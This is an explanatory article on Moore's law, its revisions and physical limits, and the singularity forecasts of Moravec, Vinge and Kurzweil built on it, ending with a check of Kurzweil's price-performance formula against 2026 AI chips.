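# Moore's law, exponential technology trends and the case for accelerating change toward superhuman machine intelligence

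## Moore's law, exponential growth and the argument built on them

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, estimated the interval at one year in 1965 and revised it to about two years in 1975.

Since the 1980s, several writers have built a much larger argument about machine intelligence on Moore's law, although the law itself does not concern intelligence. The most prominent are the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They hold that technology continues biological evolution, that its pace keeps rising, and that machines will therefore surpass human intelligence within decades. The argument moves from an engineering record to a theory of history to a forecast, so no one kind of evidence can settle all of it.

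### Four growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant percentage in each period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years, for example, grows by about 41 percent a year. It reaches 32 after ten years, 1,024 after twenty and 32,768 after thirty. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays at two years however large it gets. On an ordinary graph, the curve looks flat in the early years and nearly vertical in the last few. On a logarithmic plot, exponential growth appears as a straight line, because the vertical axis gives the same height to every tenfold increase, from 1 to 10 as from 1,000 to 10,000, so every doubling raises the line by the same amount.

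An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit. The standard form is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls as the quantity approaches the limit. With a ceiling of 1,000, the quantity in the example reaches 31 after ten years, compared with 32 under unlimited growth. Hardly any real measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two at that point. By year twenty they differ by a factor of two, and by year thirty growth on the S-curve has almost stopped.

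Growth can also be faster than exponential. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially. The doubling time might halve every decade, for example, from two years to one year to six months. The numbers become enormous but remain finite at any given date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time halves with every *doubling*. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and all these intervals together add up to only four years. At year four the formula reaches infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity.

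| Growth from a start of 1 | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 2 years | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| S-curve with a limit of 1,000 | 2 | 31 | 506 | 970 |
| Double-exponential, doubling time halving each decade | 2.1 | 148 | 3.3 million | 1.6 quadrillion |
| Hyperbolic, first doubling in 2 years | 2 | infinite at year 4 | – | – |

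### A short history of the argument

Speculation about accelerating technology is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

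The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, one of the founders of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. This single sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, and it does not mention intelligent machines. It follows a contrasting remark by von Neumann that humanity might lose interest in science altogether and turn to different things.

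The statistician Irving John Good proposed a mechanism for accelerating progress in machine intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person in every kind of intellectual work, a definition that Vinge (1993) quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Designing machines is one such kind of work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and such machines to design all the later ones. The first would be the last invention that people need ever make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it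 more likely than not that this would happen in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it or on any growth curve.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected machines to match humans within forty years. He later explained the calculation behind this forecast in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He estimated the retina's computing power from computer-vision steps that do roughly the same job, scaled that up to the whole brain by neuron count, and got ten trillion operations a second. He then extended the historical fall in computing costs to find when a $10,000 computer would deliver that much, and got 2020 or 2030. This method can estimate when the hardware will be available, but not when the software will be.

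Vinge relied on the same trend. Citing Moravec, he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that progress in hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve", and largely for that reason he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend heavily on better hardware. Vinge argued that progress will quicken once a greater intelligence drives it, and that this progress will include the creation of still greater intelligences in still less time. He called this event the Singularity. He considered superhuman intellect its essence, and noted that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary technical progress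 in mind.

Kurzweil combined these ideas into a general theory. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described an ever closer connection between human and artificial intelligence. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued at length that evolutionary processes, including technological change, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. In this account, Moore's law covers only the fifth "paradigm" of computing, the integrated circuit, which followed electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, and he argued that each one follows an S-curve until it reaches its limit. He expected Moore's law to reach its limit by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits taking its place.

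Kurzweil extended the theory in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry to a cosmos saturated with intelligence. He predicted that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate a human brain by 2010 and that personal computers would have it by 2020. Good software models of human intelligence would follow by the mid-2020s, and by the end of that decade a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He put the Singularity itself at 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept that date, along with 2029 for human-level AI.

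These works persuade largely by contrasting exponential growth with what people expect. Kurzweil points out that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, so even experts project today's pace into the future. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade has twice the rate of 2000, the next four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, the total is 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is closer to 14,800. The calculation only restates the premise in a more striking form, and there is no agreed unit for the "rate of progress" it assumes. Kurzweil also writes of a "knee of the curve" after which growth turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point. Rescaling the axes moves the apparent knee.

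He uses the word "singularity" more carefully than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He introduces it with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, but then states that growth rates in his own forecast stay finite and would only look like a rupture to humans without technological enhancement. His Singularity is a period of change too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and a double-exponential curve is enough to produce it. Other authors use the word differently, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories of what the process would be.

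### The argument in five steps

Kurzweil's version is the fullest, and it reduces to five steps:

1. Computing per dollar has grown exponentially through several different technologies.
2. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, so the growth continues.
3. This is one case of a general speeding-up that began with life on Earth.
4. Enough computing, with software to match, yields human-level intelligence.
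5. Machines then improve machines, and the pace rises further.

Step 3 draws on cosmic history to support the claim about computers in step 2. That claim, that a new technology always arrives in time, rests on four past successions in computing, from calculators to chips, and four cases are a weak basis for a law. If every evolutionary process speeds up by its nature, the next succession is to be expected rather than a matter of luck. Without this general law, step 2 is an extrapolation, though perhaps a good one.

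Between steps 3 and 4, the argument moves from the growth of a quantity to the making of a mind. Kurzweil acknowledges this in the 2001 essay, where he calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and looks to the study of the brain for the missing software. He argues that scanning techniques are also improving exponentially, so researchers will be able to copy the brain's methods. For step 5, he adds to Good's reasons that machines can pass a learned skill to one another in seconds, that their circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons, and that they will have access to their own source code.

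### Three conclusions that people run together

The argument from Moore's law to superhuman machine intelligence contains at least three claims, though supporters and critics tend to treat it as a single claim about exponential technology. The first is that computing per dollar will keep doubling at about the present interval. The second is that this interval will shrink. The third is that machines will become superhuman.

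Continued growth needs only the first two steps, but a rising growth rate needs a further cause. Kurzweil argues that as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, which adds a second level of exponential growth to the one that better tools provide. By 2005 he could point to an industry with more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue, compared with a handful of projects in the 1940s. But budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever. If they level off, his own account implies ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Superhuman machines require enough computing and the right software, so whether computing grows along a straight line or a rising curve on the logarithmic plot mainly affects when they could arrive.

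One step of the argument can therefore fail without making the others false. If historians found no general acceleration from the first cells to the internet, the record of computer costs would not change. If engineers found no successor to the silicon chip, human-level intelligence could still follow, provided machines already had enough computing power by then. Machines might also reach human level and then improve only slowly, because each advance proved harder than the last.

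Vinge considered what would happen if step 4 failed. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, leaving the hardware of 1993 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, or the philosophical arguments against machine minds might be sound. He thought hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful computers and perhaps a golden age, after which progress would end. Although the steps are logically separate, they may depend on one another in practice, since Vinge thought hardware could keep improving only if machines could take over part of the designers' work.

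According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts the argument but doesn't treat its conclusion as certain. He thinks a "posthuman" future depends on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he considers both conditions likely but not guaranteed. Fisher and Severini call this the weak form of the position, in contrast to the strong form held by Vinge and Kurzweil, who consider the outcome inevitable.

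One can also expect superhuman machines without relying much on Moore's law. Alan Turing wrote in 1951, before the law existed, that machines, once they had begun to think, would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good published a first version of his intelligence explosion in 1959, six years before Moore's article. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later took the possibility of an intelligence explosion as its whole subject, yet suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that required new insight and would not simply "fall to Moore's Law".

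## Moore's forecasts, their revisions and the physical limits of chips

The doubling that Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil extrapolated began as a claim about manufacturing costs. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore to predict the next ten years of the chip business. Moore ran the research laboratory of Fairchild Semiconductor and would co-found Intel three years later. Many customers still wanted to buy separate transistors (the electrical switches inside a computer) and design their own circuits. Moore set out to persuade them that whole circuits on one piece of silicon would be cheaper.

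### The cheapest number of components

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) started from two opposing effects on cost. A small piece of silicon costs about the same to process and package however many components it holds, so adding components lowers the cost of each one. But each added component also raises the chance of a defect that ruins the whole chip, so the manufacturer has to throw more chips away. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components per chip.

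A simplified calculation shows why that number changes. Suppose each component has a probability p of a fatal defect. A chip with n components works with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the cost per working component is proportional to 1 / [n(1 − p)ⁿ], which is lowest when n is about 1/p. With a defect rate of 2 percent, the cost per working component is lowest at about 50 components per chip. If engineers halve the defect rate, it is lowest at about 100, and each working component costs about half as much.

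Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per circuit in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965. He then drew a line through five data points, by the count in the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The first was a single transistor from 1959, not an integrated circuit, and the last was a product that Fairchild had not yet released. The number of components doubled every year along this line, and ten more doublings gave 65,000 by 1975.

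Moore checked that the forecast was physically possible. Existing methods could fit 250,000 components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He also thought that so many components would not overheat, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every source of heat, and because smaller components can run faster for the same power per unit area.

Moore's forecast for 1975 was close. The most complex chip on his updated graph was an Intel memory with 16,384 bits, which he counted as about 32,000 components. That was half the number he had forecast. It amounted to nine doublings in ten years, a figure the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* also gives. Moore later said he had not expected much precision.

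### Why the doubling time became two years

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split past growth into its sources to see how long each could last. A yearly doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together a factor of 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layouts that filled space once lost to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components.

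This third source was nearly exhausted. The new memory was a charge-coupled device, which stores information as packets of charge in directly adjacent cells, with almost no unused space. Moore expected cleverness to contribute another factor of four at most. Larger chips and finer lines alone had supplied a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. He projected a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

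Moore expected the yearly doubling to last until about 1980 because he knew that Intel was working on bigger charge-coupled memories. Those memories never reached the market because alpha particles from the packaging corrupted the stored data, and growth slowed immediately. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore admitted that his calculation had been better than his forecast, which he had adjusted to fit "too much information". By then, line widths on chips had been shrinking at nearly the same exponential rate for about 35 years.

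Breaking the growth into its causes matters for extrapolation because in 1975 it let Moore foresee a slowdown that the graph did not yet show. A forecaster who simply extended the graph would have predicted 1,024-fold growth over the next decade instead of 32-fold.

### Where "18 months" came from

Many accounts give the doubling time as 18 months. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi quotes Moore's denial: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." Moore attributed the figure to a colleague at Intel, usually identified as the executive David House, who estimated how fast chip performance would grow by combining the two-year doubling of components with rising clock speeds (the rates of the regular signals that time a chip's steps). The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) found nobody who could trace the number to its original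 source, so the attribution rests largely on recollection.

Tuomi objects that clock speeds rose too slowly in the 1980s for performance to double every 18 months. But by his own figures, clock speeds rose fourfold over the first decade of desktop computers, or doubled every five years. Combined with a doubling of transistors every two years, that gives 0.7 performance doublings a year, or one every 17 months, if twice as many transistors do twice as much work per tick. That assumption is weak, because the instruction rates of Intel's processors doubled only about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s.

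### Dennard scaling

Nine years later, researchers at IBM developed Moore's remark about heat into a theory. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) studied how to shrink the type of transistor that nearly all chips now use. In this transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate switches on a current through a channel beneath it. If engineers shorten only the channel, the gate loses control of the current.

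Their answer was to change everything together. They divided all dimensions by a factor κ, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. They divided the voltages by κ as well, and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by κ. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, and the rest follows in a few steps:

- The current through the transistor falls by κ.
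- Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, also falls by κ, because the area shrinks by κ² while the insulating layer gets thinner by κ.
- Switching time is capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls by κ.
- Power is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
- Area falls by κ² too, so power per unit of area doesn't change.

They tested this with κ = 5, comparing transistors whose insulating layer was 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick with others whose layer was 20. When they rescaled the measurements by five, the two sets of curves nearly matched, except that electrons moved about 10 percent less easily through the more heavily treated silicon. Shrunken wires take as long as before to carry a signal between transistors, even though the transistors themselves switch faster.

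In practice the scaling factor κ was about 1.4 per generation of chips, according to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012). Each generation therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same area and ran them 40 percent faster, with the same heat output. Moore called this an exception to Murphy's law because making things smaller improved everything at once. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the component count could not have kept doubling for decades without this scaling, because chips would eventually have melted.

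### Why clock speeds stalled

The power a chip uses per unit of area is the number of transistors in that area times the capacitance of each, the clock rate and the square of the voltage. Keeping this power from rising as transistors shrink and clock rates increase therefore depends on the voltage continuing to fall. The table applies the formula to one generation of shrinking by a factor of 1.4, with and without lower voltage.

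| Change in one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Clock rate | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Power per transistor | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×0.7 |
| Power per area | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak some current even when they are switched off. Below the threshold voltage, the current at room temperature shrinks tenfold for about every 60 millivolts that the voltage drops. This figure depends on the heat energy of the electrons, not on the size of the device, and Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that it does not scale. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts therefore raises the idle current about tenfold, which wastes too much power on a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors.

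The supply voltage had fallen to roughly 1.2 volts by the mid-2000s, and today's leading chips still need about 0.7. If designers had kept dividing it by 1.4 every two years from 2005, it would have reached 0.04 volts by 2025, too little to change the current by even a factor of ten. The insulating layer under the gate had also shrunk to about five atoms by the mid-2000s, thin enough for electrons to leak through. Manufacturers solved that problem with new insulating materials from 2007, but they had no similar fix for the threshold voltage.

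Chip makers had never followed Dennard's rules exactly. They held the voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that new parts would work in existing systems, and accepted hotter chips. By 2005 they could not tolerate much more heat, so they stopped raising the clock rate. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles a second in 1971, and its Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in late 2004, a 5,000-fold increase. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors peaked at a little over 6 billion.

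Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, but these help only when programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that the performance of single processors had stopped growing exponentially early in the century. Component counts continued to rise without Dennard scaling, which qualifies the claim that Moore's law depended on it. However, doubling the count no longer brought a proportional gain in speed, and designers had to leave parts of a chip idle at any moment to keep it cool.

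### Chips since 2005

A two-year doubling has held up well for the largest chips. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000. In 2024 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, introduced Blackwell, which joins two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. The count per piece had doubled a little over eleven times, or about once every 26 months. But each Blackwell piece is also nearly four times as large as the Pentium 4, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 31 months. The comparison is also imperfect because the two are different kinds of chip.

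Chips have little room left to grow in area, because the machines that print circuits can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time and the largest chips are already close to that. Manufacturers can get around the limit by joining separate chips in one package, but the package contains more transistors only because it contains more chips.

Transistor density now improves slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025. For a typical mix of circuits, TSMC promises about 15 percent more transistors in the same area than with the version of its "3-nanometre" process that entered production two years earlier. At that pace, density would double in about ten years. The new process also cuts power use by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed, largely because the gate now surrounds the channel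 and controls leakage better. Intel's competing 18A process, also in production since 2025, adds power lines on the back of the chip to free space on the front.

The names of these processes once corresponded roughly to the size of the smallest features on the chip, but they no longer describe a length. In the industry's 2021 projections for a "2.1-nanometre" process, neighbouring gates are 45 nanometres apart and the closest wires are 20 nanometres apart.

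The shrinking of memory cells has slowed even more. The fast memory on processor chips uses a cell of six transistors to store each bit, and TSMC's version of this cell was the same size in 2023 as in 2020. The 2-nanometre process shrank it by less than a fifth. Makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, have been producing successive versions of a "10-nanometre class" for about a decade.

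The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected have become standard in flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Manufacturers began producing stacked flash in 2013 with 24 layers and have since passed 300. Stacking makes flash cheaper because manufacturers etch one hole through many layers at once, which builds hundreds of cells together. Processor makers have no equivalent method. They build each chip separately and then bond the chips together, so a second layer costs about as much as the first. Heat from the lower layers also has to escape through the upper ones, so stacked processors lose the cooling advantage that Moore saw in flat chips.

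Cost trends are the strongest evidence against Moore's original version of the law, which was about the cheapest component. At a chip conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented estimates in which the cost per transistor had hardly fallen since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Intel disputed similar claims for years, and manufacturers rarely publish their costs, so the exact date when the decline stalled is uncertain. Computing per dollar may still have improved since then, because better designs also contribute to it.

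Printing equipment is one reason for the cost. According to Moore, a typical machine cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. The newest lithography machines, from the Dutch company ASML, cost nearly $400 million each. They can print lines about 8 nanometres wide, compared with 13 for the previous model, but they expose only half the area at a time. Intel has adopted them for development, while TSMC has said it can do without them for its next generations of chips.

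Moore expected such costs to limit progress at least as much as physics. He calculated in 1995 that the industry would account for 1 percent of world output by about 2005 and 10 percent by 2025 if it kept growing at its historical rate. He said he would be surprised if its share went much above 1 percent. Chip sales in 2025 were roughly $800 billion, or about 0.7 percent of world output.

Chip makers and their suppliers also abandoned the shared roadmap they had published since the 1990s, which set out what each future generation of chips would require. Its final edition, in 2016, projected that transistors would stop shrinking in the early 2020s. A successor under the engineering association IEEE covers a wider range of computing technology. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced chips.

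### How much room is left

Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart. The gate in a leading transistor is some 12 to 15 nanometres long, or 50 to 60 atoms, and the channel is about 20 atoms thick. When a gate is shorter than about 5 nanometres, electrons begin to tunnel through the barrier that should stop them when the transistor is off. If engineers could halve the spacing of both gates and wires, density would quadruple, which is only two more doublings. Further gains would have to come from stacking or from a different kind of device.

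Energy efficiency has more room to improve. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern transistor with its nearby wiring has a capacitance of around 10⁻¹⁶ farads, so at 0.7 volts each switching cycle uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. This is about 17,000 times the Landauer limit, so efficiency could double about 14 times before reaching it.

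Real circuits cannot get that close, because random heat would flip their switches. The chance of such an error is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a switching energy E. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second performs about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. To expect no more than one error a year, E has to be about 63 kT. That leaves room for efficiency to improve by a factor of about 190, or between seven and eight doublings. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu made a more detailed calculation in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), which included leakage and losses in wires, and estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient.

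At two to two and a half years per doubling, such a margin would last 15 to 20 years. Reversible computers could in principle go further, because Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information and they erase almost none, but no one has built a competitive one.

Predictions that chip scaling will end deserve some suspicion, because engineers have made them too early before. Chip makers in the late 1970s expected printing with light to fail by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on alternatives they didn't need. In 1995 Moore himself doubted that conventional optics could print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, and recalled that people had said the same about one micrometre. Better printing methods overcame those limits, but they can't remove the 60-millivolt rule or the spacing of atoms, which are limits of the transistor and the material.

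### Tuomi's charge and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi objected more radically, arguing that Moore's law could not end because "it never was valid", and that it had survived only through changes in its meaning. In 1965 it described the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 it described the most complex chip on the market, and by 1979 Moore was calling the curve a limit that most products fell far below. Other people then applied it to processor performance, and later to the price of computing. Moore had partly acknowledged this in 1995, when he remarked that the term had come to cover almost anything in the industry that looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

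The choice of data also helped make the growth look steady. Mollick noticed that Moore's 1975 graph contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that designers in those years had no product complex enough to use what the factories could make. He was plotting what was possible, so the omission made sense for his purpose. But in 1977 his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read magazine articles without the qualification, and readers saw twenty years of unbroken growth.

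Tuomi then counted the transistors on Intel's processors. The number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. It jumped around 2000, mainly because Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One Celeron processor went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months, and nearly all of the new ones were used for memory.

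Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in a 2003 essay on whether exponential growth is an illusion. He defended the growth of computing as a whole rather than any one version of Moore's law. In his view, Tuomi's own figures are evidence of exponential growth, and the dispute is about the doubling time.

Tuomi's data support Kurzweil on the main point. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months, very close to what Moore projected in 1975. A trend can depart from its long-run average for a decade and still return to it. Kurzweil's reply is weaker on Tuomi's other complaint, that people use evidence about one quantity to support claims about another. Developments after 2005 support that complaint. Transistor counts continued to double while clock speeds stopped rising and the cost per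 transistor levelled off, so whether Moore's law appeared to hold depended on which quantity was measured.

### Moore's law as a target

A common explanation for the law's regularity is that the industry worked to make it true. If companies plan their products around the law, it serves partly as a schedule. Intel's *Press Kit* calls the law a "golden rule" for semiconductors.

Mollick describes how competition could keep companies to such a schedule. Production costs for memory chips fell quickly with volume, so the first company to sell a new generation could undercut everyone who came later, and slow companies lost money. Companies also lost money by attempting too much at once. When the 64-kilobit generation approached in the late 1970s, American firms tried to get ahead by including techniques meant for the generation after it, and they ran into delays. Japanese firms improved their previous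 design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983, Japan had three-quarters of the world DRAM market. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, DRAM density doubled about every 26 months.

Chipmakers' use of Moore's forecast as a target cannot explain how the trend began. The number of components per chip doubled every year before 1975, faster than at any time since, yet Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his forecast then. Tuomi denies that the law drove the industry later either. He credits a series of outside inventions, including the pocket calculator, the personal computer and the internet, each of which created new demand as the old markets were filling up. His account and Mollick's are compatible, because chipmakers racing each other still needed customers.

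Chipmakers have also missed targets when the physics proved too difficult. Around 2000, Intel forecast processors running at 10 billion cycles a second by about 2011. It had the money and a strong commercial incentive to build them, but never came close. Its 10-nanometre process, planned for 2016, reached volume production about three years late, although Intel was as committed to Moore's law as any company. The shared schedule seems to have coordinated thousands of suppliers on steps that were already feasible, and perhaps made some of those steps happen sooner.

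This weakens the statistical case for extrapolation. If companies timed their products to land on the line, the fifty years of points close to it are not independent, and the close fit is weaker evidence of an underlying regularity because it partly reflects good planning. The record supports forecasts about as far ahead as the planners could see, which was around fifteen years for the roadmap. It gives much less support to the second step of Kurzweil's argument, that a new technology takes over when chips reach their limits. Chip makers kept to their schedule by refining a method they already had, and no comparable method exists yet for a successor to the silicon transistor.

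## Whether the growth of computing per dollar has itself sped up

Since about 2012 the cost of a transistor has hardly fallen, so transistor counts are no longer a good measure of how fast computing is getting cheaper. Kurzweil had already argued in the 2001 essay for counting calculations per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, instead of transistors. This measure, usually called price-performance, reflects better circuit design as well as smaller parts. It also applies to machines without transistors, so he could extend the record back to the 1890s. He concluded from the longer record that the growth rate of computing per dollar is itself rising.

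### Forty-nine machines and a formula

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale. The earliest are the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 and 1900 United States censuses. Later ones include a relay-based codebreaking machine from the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, the transistor machines of the first space launches, and the personal computer on which he dictated the essay. In remarks that Edge published, he said that engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum, and that transistors, already in use in radios, then replaced them.

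Instead of a straight line, the 49 machines formed a curve that bent upwards. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a double exponential to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In an ordinary exponential, the power of ten would rise by the same amount each year. Here the term 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) grows 3.4-fold every century, so the power of ten rises faster and faster:

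- For 2000, the term is 6 × 3.4 = 20.4. Subtracting 11 leaves 9.4, and 10^9.4 is about 2.5 billion calculations per second.
- For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is 4.505, which gives 10^16.0.
- For 2026, 3.4^1.26 is 4.674, which gives 10^17.0, or about 1.1 × 10^17.

In 2026 the exponent of ten in the formula rises by 6 × 4.674 × ln(3.4)/100 = 0.343 a year. Computing per dollar doubles each time the exponent rises by 0.301, so the doubling time is 0.301/0.343 = 0.88 years, or ten and a half months. The same calculation gives about four years for 1900 and 14.5 months for 2000. Under the formula, the doubling time halves about every 57 years.

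Kurzweil assumed in his forecast that from 2000 on, computers would mainly perform the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Today's AI chips do roughly that kind of work, so it is fair to count their cheapest operations when testing the forecast.

### The forecast against hardware on sale in 2026

A chip's speed depends on its numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Scientific programs need 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks tolerate 8 or even 4, and a chip can do many more of these low-precision calculations in the same time. The table therefore gives the precision with each price. The RTX 5090 is a graphics card for home computers. The GB300 is the AI processor on which buyers spent most in late 2025, and its price here is calculated from *Chip performance per dollar*, a data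 series by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google did not sell its TPU v6e in the period Epoch covers, so the figure for that chip is Google's estimated cost.

| Chip | Price | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | $1,999 (list) | 32-bit | 5 × 10^13 | 2,100 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about $42,000 | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 310 |
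| Google TPU v6e | about $4,000 (cost) | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 250 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | $1,999 (list) | 4-bit | 8 × 10^14 | 130 |

Adjusting for inflation would roughly halve the gaps, because Kurzweil used constant dollars and consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000. The forecast for 2026 is then too high by a factor of about 70 to 1,100. These factors slightly understate the gap, because the hardware speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach.

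The miss looks smaller when measured in years. Kurzweil's curve passed the level of today's hardware between late 2016 and 2020, so today's chips are six to nine years behind it. They are also improving more slowly than the curve. At the rate Epoch measures, they would need another ten to seventeen years to reach the level he forecast for 2026.

### Growth since 2000

Epoch AI estimates how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought in each quarter since 2023. To compare chips of different precision, it multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year through 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same rate.

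The data cover only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average over the twelve quarters still matches the longer-term rate. Nvidia's GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

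Earlier studies found similar or slower rates, none close to a doubling every ten and a half months. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and now train most neural networks. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs common in machine-learning research and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs of their day. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports a 2008 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in instructions per dollar (a doubling every 1.7 years) and every 7.7 years in arithmetic on decimal numbers per dollar (a doubling every 2.3 years).

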